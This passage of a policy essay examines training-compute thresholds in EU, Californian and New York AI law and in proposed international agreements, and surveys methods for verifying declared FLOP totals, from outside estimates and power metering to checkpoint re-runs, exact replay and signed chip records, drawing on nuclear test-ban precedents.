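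California lawmakers had considered a fixed amount. Under the version of an earlier bill, SB 1047, described by the California Assembly, a fine-tuned version of a covered model would itself have become a covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. The fixed amount is nearly the same as the EU's one-third for an original model of 10²⁶ FLOP, but one-third is about eleven times as much for a model of 10²⁷ FLOP. The Commission prefers a relative rule because training a larger model on the same new data takes more computation, so a fixed amount would treat the same kind of modification differently depending on the model's size.

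### Thresholds in law and in proposed agreements

The EU places duties on developers of models above its systemic-risk threshold but does not ban the models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10²⁵ FLOP or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. The Commission also uses a lower figure, 10²³ FLOP, to help identify general-purpose models among those that can generate language, images or video.

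These duties have applied since August 2025, and models on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, examine models and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains.

Governments have argued over whether the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold is too low. France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on local companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The Commission can change the number without new legislation. As of April 2026 it had not committed to doing so, though tens of models were likely to cross the threshold in the following months, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory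 threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The EU did amend the AI Act in 2026 to deal with problems such as missing technical standards, according to *AI Act* (European Parliament, 2025), a timeline updated in October 2026.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets a training compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The law places its heaviest duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

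New York's amended RAISE Act has the same compute threshold and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Davis Polk's *New York joins California* notes that the act also counts further training of an existing model, so a developer can't restart the count by building on earlier work. The amendment removed a requirement that the computation cost more than $100 million.

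Some proposed international agreements would go further and prohibit training above a set amount of compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the thresholds in four proposals from 2025, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, Scher and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre. The table lists these thresholds after the existing laws.

| Law or proposal | Duties, licensing or monitoring above | Ban above |
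| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | none |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | none |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | 10²⁶ | none |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² | 10²⁴ |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | not given | 10²⁵ |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ |
| Aguirre | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ |

The limits in the proposed bans differ by a factor of 1,000, so a difference of 30 percent or even a factor of two in the count is small by comparison. Counting rules matter most for runs that developers plan to keep just below a limit, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with their nuclear tests near 150 kilotons.

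Two of the proposals also limit the speed of computation. Aguirre would ban clusters faster than 10²⁰ FLOP/s. A cluster running at that limit could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in about 116 days. Miotti and colleagues set the limit at 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. At that speed, a single cluster would need more than three years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, so in practice the limit on speed would be stricter than the limit on the total.

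Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt superintelligence development until it can be done safely. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that a training run at the agreement's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would cost around a million dollars. That limit is below the paper's totals for two models already in public use, about 4 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Under the agreement, people could keep using existing models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is less than 0.3 percent of the original total, compared with the EU's threshold of one-third.

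MIRI would also monitor clusters larger than 16 H100 chips. It calculates that 16 chips would take 730 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, long enough that someone might notice. This assumes the chips run at their full 16-bit speed the whole time. At 40 percent utilisation they would take five years, or about two and a half in 8-bit arithmetic.

### FLOP as a proxy for capability

Ideally, a regulator would limit what a model can do, but MIRI points out that nobody knows a model's abilities until after training, when it may be too late to contain a dangerous one. Developers can estimate training compute in advance, and they already track it because it costs so much. The Commission adds that training compute combines model size and the amount of data in one number. Erben and colleagues consider it the best measure available before a model is released because of these advantages, and outsiders may be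 able to check it without seeing the model's design.

Training compute is also connected to capability. In Erben and colleagues' data on 231 language models, larger training runs generally produced models that predicted text better. But MIRI notes that accuracy at predicting text has no fixed relation to the abilities people worry about, and that forecasts based on it assume training methods and data quality stay the same.

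MIRI cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of about three each year, and thinks the recent trend is faster. At a factor of three, a capability that required 10²⁵ FLOP would require about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP three years later. A fixed limit therefore allows more capable models every year. More models also exceed it, because the largest training runs grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. Forecasts by Erben and colleagues for the number of models above 10²⁵ FLOP at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007.

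These two trends are reasons to move the threshold in opposite directions, so whether 10²⁵ is too high or too low depends partly on what the threshold is for. Erben and colleagues want regulators to concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models, so they recommend raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶ and reviewing it twice a year. MIRI wants to keep models below a fixed level of capability, which would require governments to lower the threshold as training methods improve. To try to avoid this, MIRI also proposes restricting research into better methods.

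FLOP totals also leave out the computation a model does after training, when it is answering questions. Many recent models work through a problem at length before answering, and they often do better with more time. A limit based on training compute also gives developers a reason to favour distillation, fine-tuning that takes little compute, and longer reasoning, which weaken the link between the total and what the model can do.

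These weaknesses are easier to accept in a rule that triggers scrutiny than in a ban. The EU can exempt an unremarkable model that crosses the threshold and add a dangerous one that falls below it. If a ban is meant to prevent a dangerous model from ever existing and its threshold is too high, a correction made after such a model is trained comes too late. MIRI admits that nobody knows how much computation superintelligence would require, and calls its choice of 10²⁴ FLOP a gamble that this amount would not be enough with the methods and data available when the agreement begins.

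## Checking a declared FLOP total

Existing laws rely on developers to report their own training compute. A developer could avoid a threshold by understating a run's size or by not reporting the run. A checker therefore has to find out how much computation went into a declared model and what else the developer's chips were doing. From a distance, a checker can only estimate either one roughly. Better figures require meters in the data centre, copies of the developer's work, or chips that keep trustworthy records.

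### Estimates from outside the data centre

An outsider can apply the hardware formula to whatever is publicly known about a run. Companies sometimes announce how many chips they have bought, and satellite photographs and electricity use indicate roughly how large a data centre is.

Suppose a company trains a model on 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) at 35 percent utilisation. The total is

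100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The outsider will not know these inputs exactly. According to Erben and colleagues, the largest training runs usually last two to four months, so someone who knew nothing else could guess 85 days and usually be within a factor of 1.4 of the true length. Utilisation usually falls between 20 and 60 percent, which is within a factor of about 1.7 of the 35 percent in the example.

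If the number of chips, the utilisation and the duration are each uncertain by a factor of 1.5, and the errors are independent, the uncertainty factor F for the total is

F = exp(√3 × ln 1.5) ≈ 2.0

The true total then probably lies between 1.3 × 10²⁶ and 5.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An outsider could be confident that the run exceeded California's threshold of 10²⁶, but could not tell whether a developer that declared 1.5 × 10²⁶ was lying. If all three errors are in the same direction, the estimate can be wrong by a factor of 3.4.

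Electricity use offers a check on the number of chips. The largest training runs now draw more than 100 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training*. When engineers measured a server with eight H100 chips during training, it drew at most about 8.4 kilowatts, below the manufacturer's rating of 10.2 kilowatts. At the measured figure, 100,000 chips would draw 105 megawatts, but an outsider using the manufacturer's rating would count only about 82,000. Cooling and other equipment also use power, so an outsider who attributed the site's whole supply to servers would count too many chips. The power reading also doesn't show whether the chips are training a model or answering users' questions.

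A published comparison suggests that a factor of two is realistic when developers disclose a good deal. Erben and colleagues cite earlier work in which the hardware and parameter formulas differed by at most a factor of two, even though the estimators had to guess some of the inputs. But such a comparison measures only how far two estimates disagree, and both can be wrong in the same direction. For many models the inputs are harder to find. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a large database of AI models, explains in *Estimation* that papers often do not report training compute clearly, so it estimates the figure and records its confidence.

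Some disagreements come only from how operations are counted. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* points out that chip makers usually count a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, but some software counts the pair as one. A checker who misses this difference can accuse an honest developer of understating its total by half.

A regulator can narrow the range by asking for documents. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing a developer's two estimates with a third, based on the energy used in training, and treating a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence that the developer has not complied. A developer that understated its total by a factor of five could pass that test. All three estimates may also rest on figures that the developer supplied, and a developer that lied carefully would make the estimates agree.

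Companies that rent out computing power are a more independent source, because their billing records list how many chips a customer had and for how long. This gives an upper limit on the customer's training compute, since some of the chips may have been idle or doing other work. The records are less useful when the developer owns the data centre or splits a run among several providers. About three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so the European Commission would often need another government's help to get the records.

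A regulator could also estimate the total from a finished model's test results, because models trained with more computation generally do better. Erben and colleagues suggest this for spot checks. The method needs no access to the developer's systems, but a regulator using it can't tell a large run from an efficient one. If training methods become three times as efficient in a year, a regulator who uses last year's models for comparison will estimate three times the true total.

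### Accounting for all the chip time

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes a method called compute accounting. Inspectors measure the total computing a data centre did, add up the computing used by the jobs its operator declared, and check a sample of those jobs. They then assess whether the unexplained remainder could hide a training run above the limit.

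The simplest version counts chip-hours. The site in the example has 100,000 chips and runs for 90 days, which gives 216 million chip-hours. Inspectors convert the declared work into the same unit:

chip-hours explained = declared FLOP / (peak FLOP per chip-hour × utilisation)

Inspectors have to assume a high utilisation. If they assume 35 percent and the operator secretly achieves 50, the operator finishes its declared work early and can use the spare time for something else. But a high assumption makes an honest operator look suspicious. If inspectors assume 50 percent and the chips ran at 40, even a complete declaration accounts for only 80 percent of the chip time. The remaining 43 million chip-hours would be enough for a run of 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 50 percent utilisation.

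The limit that inspectors are enforcing determines how much of this unexplained time they can tolerate. The table assumes that a hidden run at the example site would also reach 50 percent utilisation.

| Limit on training compute | Share of chip time needed to reach it in 90 days | Share needed in a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 26 percent | 6.3 percent |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.6 percent | 0.63 percent |
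| 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.26 percent | 0.063 percent |

Inspectors who can explain 90 percent of the chip time could therefore rule out a hidden run that reached 10²⁶ FLOP within 90 days, but not one that took a year. Under the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP that MIRI proposes, they would have to explain nearly all the chip time. They would also have to add up the unexplained time across sites, because several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together, as Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Baker and colleagues accept that sensors outside the chips are most useful where a small amount of undeclared computing would not matter much.

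In the second version, inspectors estimate the number of operations by multiplying the energy the chips use by the number of operations a chip performs per joule. That rate depends on the workload, number format, data movement and chip temperature. Inspectors also have to allow for recomputation, which uses energy but need not appear in the declared total. If the chips repeat the whole forward pass and the developer leaves this out, an honest declaration accounts for only 75 percent of the estimated operations. If inspectors accept recomputation as the explanation for the rest, a developer that does not recompute can use that quarter of its operations for something else. A treaty could forbid recomputation, but this would make training less efficient.

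In the third version, inspectors check whether the pattern of power use or data traffic over time fits the declared job. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) built a program that recognises training from readings Nvidia chips already provide, such as temperature, clock speed and power. It was right 98.2 percent of the time when the operator was not trying to deceive it. But the readings come from software the operator controls, and at present an outsider cannot tell real readings from forged ones.

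Meters on the power supply of each server would be harder to forge. The operator could examine them for hidden functions, and inspectors could seal them and read them on site. A few meters can cover a whole data centre, but their readings include the power used by the cooling system and every other machine. Metering each chip is more accurate but may require redesigning the server, and there are millions of chips to cover.

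Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a site into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Inspectors might then not need to estimate the work of every chip, because the groups could not exchange the large amounts of data that a big training run requires. The groups could still answer users' questions, since text contains little data. The arrangement requires physical access and continued monitoring, but inspectors would not have to see any code.

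### A prototype that estimates FLOP from power

In 2026 a researcher tested whether someone who cannot see the code could work out the FLOP of language-model training from power readings. The prototype ran on two linked Nvidia V100s, older chips that companies once used to train leading AI systems. It recorded how much power each chip drew, how busy its memory was, and how much data passed between the two.

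The estimator first subtracts the energy the chips use when idle. It then removes the energy spent on things other than arithmetic:

FLOP = (E − m × M − n × N − p × t) / e

E is the remaining energy, M is the data moved to and from memory, N is the data moved between the chips, and t is the duration. The constant m is the energy needed to move a unit of data to or from memory, n is the energy needed to move a unit between the chips, p is a fixed overhead in watts, and e is the energy per operation. The researcher calibrated these constants on training jobs whose true FLOP a separate program had counted from the sizes of the matrices.

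The test used 88 versions of a small training job, which differed in features such as model size and text length. Each version ran ten times. The researcher fitted the constants to two-thirds of the versions and tested them on the rest, then repeated this with 200 random splits.

With all three signals, the median error was 15.1 percent. It fell to 12.9 percent when the estimator used only power, and to 10.4 percent when a small neural network replaced the formula. *Estimating LLM Training FLOPs on the Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* describes an earlier prototype by the same researcher, which had an error of less than 10 percent on a single small board. The power-only result is encouraging because ordinary meters can measure power, while reading the traffic between chips needs special equipment.

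If the errors in the logarithm of the total are normally distributed, a median error of 10.4 percent corresponds to an uncertainty factor of about 1.3 at 95 percent confidence, the same accuracy American officials claimed for CORRTEX at Soviet test sites. However, much of the error seems to have come from the type of job rather than from chance, since the first estimator's median result was still more than 20 percent off for many versions. A developer that used one such configuration for months would get the same error throughout, and more readings would not reduce it.

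The researcher then tried five ways to fool the system. The rules allowed full control of the chips but no interference with the readings, and a disguised job could use at most twice the chip time of a normal one. The methods involved interrupting the job, slowing it down, limiting the chips' power, and choosing unusual settings for the model or for the amount of data in each step.

Interruptions made the monitoring program record one job as four separate ones. Slowing the job down or limiting the power did not noticeably worsen the estimates, but some of the unusual settings did. The most effective method raised the median error to about 25 percent, and in the worst case the estimate was 41 percent too low. An error that large would make a run of 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP appear to be at a limit of 10²⁶. The neural network had been the most accurate on ordinary jobs but was the easiest to fool.

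The interruptions would matter less in compute accounting, where inspectors add up all the work at a site without first separating it into jobs. The underestimates are more serious because they would make the total too low.

The test conditions were far from those of a real data centre. Two chips cannot reproduce the failures, delays and mixed workloads of a cluster of 100,000. The jobs processed random tokens, so the test did not show whether a developer could train a useful model with the settings that fooled the estimator. All the jobs used 16-bit arithmetic. The readings came from the chips' own sensors and software, which a real operator might falsify. The same person designed the estimator and the attacks, and an independent team might have found better attacks.

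### Re-running samples of the training

Power readings can show that chips were busy, but not that they trained the declared model. To check whether they did, inspectors can repeat part of the training. During a run, developers regularly save copies of the model's parameters, called checkpoints. Inspectors choose two neighbouring checkpoints at random, start from the first, run the declared code on the declared data, and see whether they arrive at the second.

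If a proportion p of the segments is false and inspectors check k of them, the chance of finding at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If 1 percent of the segments are false, 300 checks give a 95 percent chance of catching at least one. The number of checks does not depend on the length of the run, so checking shorter segments takes less compute. If a developer divides a run of 10²⁶ FLOP into 1,000 segments, 300 checks would repeat 30 percent of the training. With 100,000 segments, they would repeat only 0.3 percent, but the developer would have to store 100,000 checkpoints. For a model with 405 billion parameters at two bytes each, that is about 81,000 terabytes.

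This check can confirm a FLOP total because the segments form a chain, in which each segment starts where the last ended and the first starts from random numbers. Once inspectors know how many FLOP a segment took, they can add up the whole chain. A developer that wanted to understate the total would have to leave out part of the chain, for example by starting from a model it had already trained in secret. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend that inspectors check that the starting values and the order of the training data are random. They cite experiments by Choi and colleagues (2023), who also tested whether each checkpoint had memorised the data it was most recently trained on, as a genuine checkpoint should.

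Random sampling can easily miss a very short false part. If a developer joins the records of two different runs, only the segment at the join is wrong, and checking 100 of 1,000 segments has a 10 percent chance of including it. Baker and colleagues recommend adding tests that take little compute, so that inspectors can apply them to every segment.

Reinforcement learning is harder to check because the model generates its own training data as it learns, so nobody can put the data in a random order beforehand. Inspectors would need other evidence that the data came from the model at that stage of training. This problem matters more as developers use a larger share of their computation for reinforcement learning.

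Inspectors also have to look for exaggeration. A developer might overstate the computation in harmless jobs to hide chip time it had spent on a secret run. It could declare the same work twice, or submit code with operations that the chips never carried out. Baker and colleagues suggest searching for duplicates and examining the code for unnecessary steps, and consider the extra operations the harder problem.

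Unlike an outside estimate, this method requires the developer's code, data and parameters. The two sides could run the checks in a shared, guarded facility, which Baker and colleagues call a trusted cluster, so that inspectors could use this material without taking it away. The inspectors would supply and operate the machines, while the developer would control the building's exits and communications and limit what information left it.

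### Exact replay of a trained model's answers

An honest re-run may not match the original exactly, because chips round the result after almost every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different answer. Inspectors usually have to accept an approximate match, which leaves a dishonest operator some room to change the work undetected.

For inference, the use of a trained model to produce answers, this allowance is mostly unnecessary. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran language models repeatedly with two widely used programs and got bit-for-bit identical results when certain conditions were held fixed. Results also matched across different physical chips of the same type. The only exceptions were some models with compressed parameters, whose software added partial results in whatever order the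 chip finished them.

To repeat the calculation, a checker needs to know:

- the model of chip
- the exact parameters of the AI model
- how the work was divided among chips
- the software versions
- the batch size, which is the number of texts the chips processed together at each step

Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one number per step.

Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the chips' rounding on ordinary processors, so a checker does not need to own the same chips or trust their manufacturer. The main tests used parts of Qwen3-4B, a language model with about 4 billion parameters. In one test on a 4,000-token text, the program correctly predicted every bit of about 71 million intermediate values from an Nvidia A100. It also reproduced the complete model on that chip for short texts, and one type of component on several newer chips. On the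 H100 it failed for some very short texts, where Nvidia's software used a method that Cankaya had not reproduced.

The amount of computing needed depends on how many answers the checker samples. If an operator misreports 0.1 percent of its records, 3,200 samples give a 96 percent chance of finding at least one misreported record. Cankaya calculates that checking 3,200 texts of average length each day would take the raw speed of about three server processors, and assumes that imitating the chips' rounding would take at least ten times as much. With much longer texts and ten times as many samples, the number of processors rises into the thousands. An expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues estimated that emulating AI chips would take around 10,000 times as much computing, which would make the program practical only for very small samples. Re-running the work on chips of the same model makes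 emulation unnecessary.

Operators can claim that their chips were busy answering users, and exact replay helps inspectors check this, although it does not directly measure training compute. The batch size is especially useful because it shows how much work the chips were doing at once. Cankaya found that it often left a trace in the rounding errors. But when the chips read in texts longer than about 4,000 tokens, the results were the same for every batch size, so they could not reveal whether the operator had processed undeclared text at the same time. The trace also could not be distinguished from the normal differences between chips when Cankaya repeated work from one chip generation directly on another.

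Cankaya did not test the same approach on training, and nobody has yet shown that it works there. Some training software adds numbers in an unpredictable order, especially during backpropagation. Versions with a fixed order exist, and a treaty could require them. The Chinese company DeepSeek says it uses them.

### Signed records from the chips

The most intrusive approach builds the record-keeping into the chips. Chips already have counters that measure their activity, but an inspector has to know that the operator has not altered the readings. Baker and colleagues propose using secure boot, which lets a chip run only approved system software. That software would record each job and sign the record with a secret key stored in the chip. An outsider could then check the signature to detect any later change.

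Records of this kind could trace a model back to the start of its training. Each would contain the amount of computation in a job and a digital fingerprint of the parameters at its beginning and end. Suppose the records show 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the original training, 3 × 10²⁵ for further training by a second company and 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning. If the fingerprints connect the three jobs, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, although no single job reached 10²⁶. The reliability of the total depends on the rule for what to include, and the system software must be able to recognise the relevant parameters even if the developer disguises them.

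An operator might also withhold a record. Each chip could keep a permanent count of the records it has signed, so that inspectors would notice a missing one. Inspectors could also compare the recorded chip-hours with the total for the site, as in compute accounting.

Signed records could be much more precise than power readings, but only if the chips are secure. Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips could withstand a determined government. They cite a report in which Intel counted 55 weaknesses found in 2024 in its own security features and those of its competitor AMD. Some flaws are in the hardware, where a software update cannot repair them, and replacing 4 million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The manufacturer may also be in the country under inspection, and could have built in a hidden way to bypass the records.

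In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), Petrie, Aarne and colleagues propose putting each AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a second, simpler processor. This processor would monitor everything that enters and leaves the chip and combine its records with those of other enclosures. It could then sign a statement that a model had used less than a certain total of FLOP, without giving the exact figure. If someone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase its secret keys. The design would be public, so both sides could inspect it. Petrie and colleagues believe that some version is feasible, but expect early ones to be less secure. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips.

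### What a developer would have to reveal

Model parameters are valuable and easy to copy, so a developer will want to know exactly what inspectors can see. Power meters reveal the least, but detailed physical measurements of a chip can still give away features of the model's design. The table shows how each method could protect parameters and code, and how far researchers have tested it.

| Method | How parameters and code stay secret | Tests so far |
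| --- | --- | --- |
| Outside estimates | The outsider never receives them | In regular use, but the true total is often unknown |
| Power readings | Inspectors see only physical measurements | Two older chips and small artificial jobs |
| Re-running training | Checks take place in a jointly guarded facility | Limited experiments on records of training |
| Exact replay of inference | The operator stores a fingerprint of each result, but replay needs the parameters, so it also requires a guarded facility | Exact matches on several Nvidia chips, mostly with parts of one small model |
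| Signed records | Inspectors see a signed summary, or run approved tests on encrypted data | A limited version exists, but not a complete system |
| Sealed second processor | Inspectors learn only whether a statement is true | Design only |

Indirect measurements reveal the least, but MIRI's *Summary* of the work by Scher and Thiergart, published in March 2026, says they are hard to protect against deliberate deception. It suggests giving inspectors temporary access to sample jobs so they can learn what power use and network traffic to expect from harmless work. Scher and Thiergart estimate that most of the technical methods need years of development, and they think physical inspections could often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. None of the tests described here verified the FLOP total of a complete, large training run.

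## Which test-ban remedies would work for compute limits

The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with uncertain yield measurements in four main ways. They calibrated their estimates on explosions of known size, agreed to tolerate small accidental breaches, set monitoring rights to begin at planned yields well below the limit, and used instruments that recorded the shock wave without capturing the weapon's secrets. The table lists the condition each remedy depended on and whether training runs meet it. Nobody has tried these remedies in an AI agreement, so the last column is a judgement.

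| Remedy | Condition in the nuclear case | Do training runs meet it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calibration | Tests at one site shared much the same rock | Yes for one type of chip and job, until either changes |
| Stated tolerance | A tester could exceed the limit by accident | Rarely, though checkers' errors still need an allowance |
| Triggers below the limit | Testers planned yields months ahead, and seismometers could detect undeclared tests | Developers plan ahead, but an undeclared run sends no comparable signal |
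| Limited instruments | The host could block secret signals and still let the visitors measure the shock wave | Possibly, but nobody has shown it against a determined government |

### A joint reference run

Several works on AI cite the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment as a precedent. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, credit it with helping arms control and conclude that verification research may be particularly well suited to cooperation between rivals. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes it as a test of seismic monitoring and omits the cables that the American government most wanted to try.

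*AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a 2026 post by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes two pilots and cites the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment as an inspiration. Amodo is building a system that repeats declared work on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The startup Lucid Computing runs a testbed of H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks. That team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including negative ones.

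Others want governments to start work on verification before they have a treaty. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, calls for joint technical tests before negotiating positions harden, perhaps beginning with parallel national or unofficial exercises. The Institute for Progress recommends that the United States use its AI talks with China to prepare verification measures. This approach also has a nuclear precedent. Arms Control Wonk's *Joint Verification Experiments* recounts how the Natural Resources Defense Council set out in 1986 to have monitoring ready by the time diplomats needed it.

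None of these proposals seems to include a training run of agreed size that two rivals measure together. The following design is an extrapolation from the nuclear case.

Each country trains a language model with 70 billion parameters on 2.4 trillion tokens of public text, which takes 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the standard formula. At 40 percent utilisation, 1,024 H100 chips would take about 29 days, and MIRI estimates that a run of this size costs around a million dollars. The model's design is old and public, so neither country reveals much. Visitors meter the power, record the traffic between chips and collect any signed records the chips can produce. A separate team estimates the compute from outside the site, and every team submits its figure before seeing the others.

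In 1988 the two countries had no independent measure of yield, so they treated one of the cable readings as the true value. A reference run could have a much better standard. Because both sides hold the code, data and saved parameters, they can count the operations from the matrix sizes, without relying on any of the meters, then re-run random segments to confirm that the chips did that work. They would also need a second total that includes recomputation, which the EU's rules leave out but a power meter registers.

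The main purpose of a joint experiment would be to learn whether a method's bias differs between countries. Suppose the visitors calibrated their power-based method on their own chips and then overestimated the host's 10²⁴ FLOP run as 1.4 × 10²⁴. Without a correction, they would later estimate a lawful run of 8 × 10²⁴ on the host's chips at 1.1 × 10²⁵, above a limit of 10²⁵. American seismologists made the same kind of mistake when they applied a yield curve from Nevada to tests in Kazakhstan.

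Ten runs of 10²³ FLOP would probably reveal more about the errors of power-based estimates than one run of 10²⁴ FLOP, at about the same cost. Those errors seem to depend largely on the type of job, and the shorter runs could vary the model's shape, the number format and the amount of data in each step.

Even then, the results might not transfer to other training runs. The seismic correction varied across the 30 kilometres of Shagan River, but the rock stayed the same from one test to the next. Chips and training methods keep changing, so a correction measured on 16-bit training of a dense model could be wrong for 8-bit training, a sparse model or reinforcement learning. The two countries would have to repeat the exercise for each major change.

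A more serious objection is that an honest run reveals little about a dishonest one. Arms Control Wonk reports that the State Department used this argument in March 1988 against a Soviet offer to test remote detection of nuclear cruise missiles on ships. It said the technology "would not be effective under realistic conditions", such as shielded warheads. A reference run could answer part of this objection by including a hostile round, in which each host secretly chooses a FLOP total and tries to make it look smaller. But a government planning to cheat would save its best methods of hiding compute for later. Calibration can remove unintended bias, but other rules have to deal with deception.

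### Tolerance and the standard of proof

The Soviet Union first raised the idea of a "mistakes" understanding in spring 1974, according to *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists. The final text of the understanding became public when the treaty went to the Senate in July 1976. Such an understanding made sense for explosions because nobody can stop one halfway.

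A developer can watch its compute total grow and stop in time, so it has much less excuse for exceeding a limit than a state testing a weapon. A compute limit instead needs an allowance for the checker's error, which the 1974 understanding did not cover.

Suppose the limit is 10²⁵ FLOP. An estimate of a run exactly at the limit would usually fall between 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.3 × 10²⁵ if the uncertainty is a factor of 1.3, and between 5 × 10²⁴ and 2 × 10²⁵ if it is a factor of two. If any estimate above 10²⁵ counted as a violation, half of the runs exactly at the limit would fail. A developer that accepted only a one-in-40 chance of failing would have to stop at 7.7 × 10²⁴ with an uncertainty factor of 1.3, and at 5 × 10²⁴, half the limit, with a factor of two.

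The parties could instead set the line for a violation high enough that a run exactly at the limit would have only a one-in-40 chance of being measured above the line. That puts the line at 1.3 × 10²⁵ or 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The table shows how often runs of different sizes would then count as violations, assuming random errors in the logarithm of the total are normally distributed.

| True size of the run | Factor of 1.3, line at 1.3 × 10²⁵ | Factor of 2, line at 2 × 10²⁵ |
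| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 × 10²⁵ (legal) | 2.5 percent | 2.5 percent |
| 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 50 percent | 11 percent |
| 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 86 percent | 21 percent |
| 2 × 10²⁵ | over 99.9 percent | 50 percent |
| 3 × 10²⁵ | practically 100 percent | 87 percent |

If the uncertainty is a factor of two, a developer could exceed the limit by 50 percent and avoid being flagged about four times in five. False alarms remain a problem under either method. If 40 runs in a year were exactly at the limit, the chance of wrongly flagging at least one would be 64 percent.

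It would therefore be sensible to use two lines. An estimate above 10²⁵ would require the developer to allow a more precise check, such as re-running parts of the training, and only the result of that check could establish a violation. If the developer refused, Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat the refusal as a violation, or presume that it hides one, as nuclear non-proliferation inspectors can. With such a rule, a government would not have to rely on a measurement too imprecise to settle the question, as American officials did in the 1980s.

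A published tolerance could become the new limit. The United States planned tests up to 150 kilotons once it had an understanding about small breaches, and a developer might plan for 1.29 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the same way. The parties can keep 10²⁵ as the legal limit and treat the margin only as a rule about evidence, so that a developer whose own records later showed 1.29 × 10²⁵ would still be in breach. They can also set the limit low enough that an extra 30 percent does no harm. This second remedy works less well if the margin is a factor of two, because the parties would have to accept runs of twice the legal size.

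Daley doubts that technical work alone can settle how much uncertainty is acceptable. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year for a complete test ban and the United States wanted seven, but neither number came from a seismologist. Opponents of a compute agreement could similarly treat every conceivable way to cheat as proof that nobody can verify it. Daley proposes that the parties agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences would be. They would also test verification methods against threats that both sides have specified, with independent replication and published uncertainty ranges. A government could still change its mind about the standard, but the change would be easier to see.

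### Triggers based on declared plans

The 1990 protocol allowed yield measurements of tests above a third of the yield limit. This was practical because a test crew chooses the device and drills the hole months ahead. Developers of large models also plan ahead, and under the European Commission's guidelines they should estimate a model's total training compute before the main training run begins. If the estimate is below the threshold, they have to keep tracking the total throughout the model's life.

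MIRI would require developers to get advance approval for any training run above a hundredth of its proposed compute limit. The governing body could monitor approved runs and pause them.

How low the trigger has to be depends on how well outsiders can estimate the size of a run declared as small. Suppose the limit is 10²⁵ FLOP and outside estimates are uncertain by a factor of two. If the trigger is a third of the limit, a lawful run just below the trigger could plausibly be estimated at as much as 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a run of 10²⁵ would be estimated below that figure about one time in eight. If the trigger is 10²⁴, a lawful run just below it should rarely be estimated above 2 × 10²⁴, and a run of 10²⁵ would practically never be estimated that low. However, the lower trigger would require many more companies to declare their runs.

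The trigger also has to apply to a model's running total of training compute, because a developer can always resume training, whereas no one can enlarge a nuclear explosion after setting it off. Thirteen jobs of 9 × 10²³ FLOP, each just below the trigger, would add up to 1.17 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

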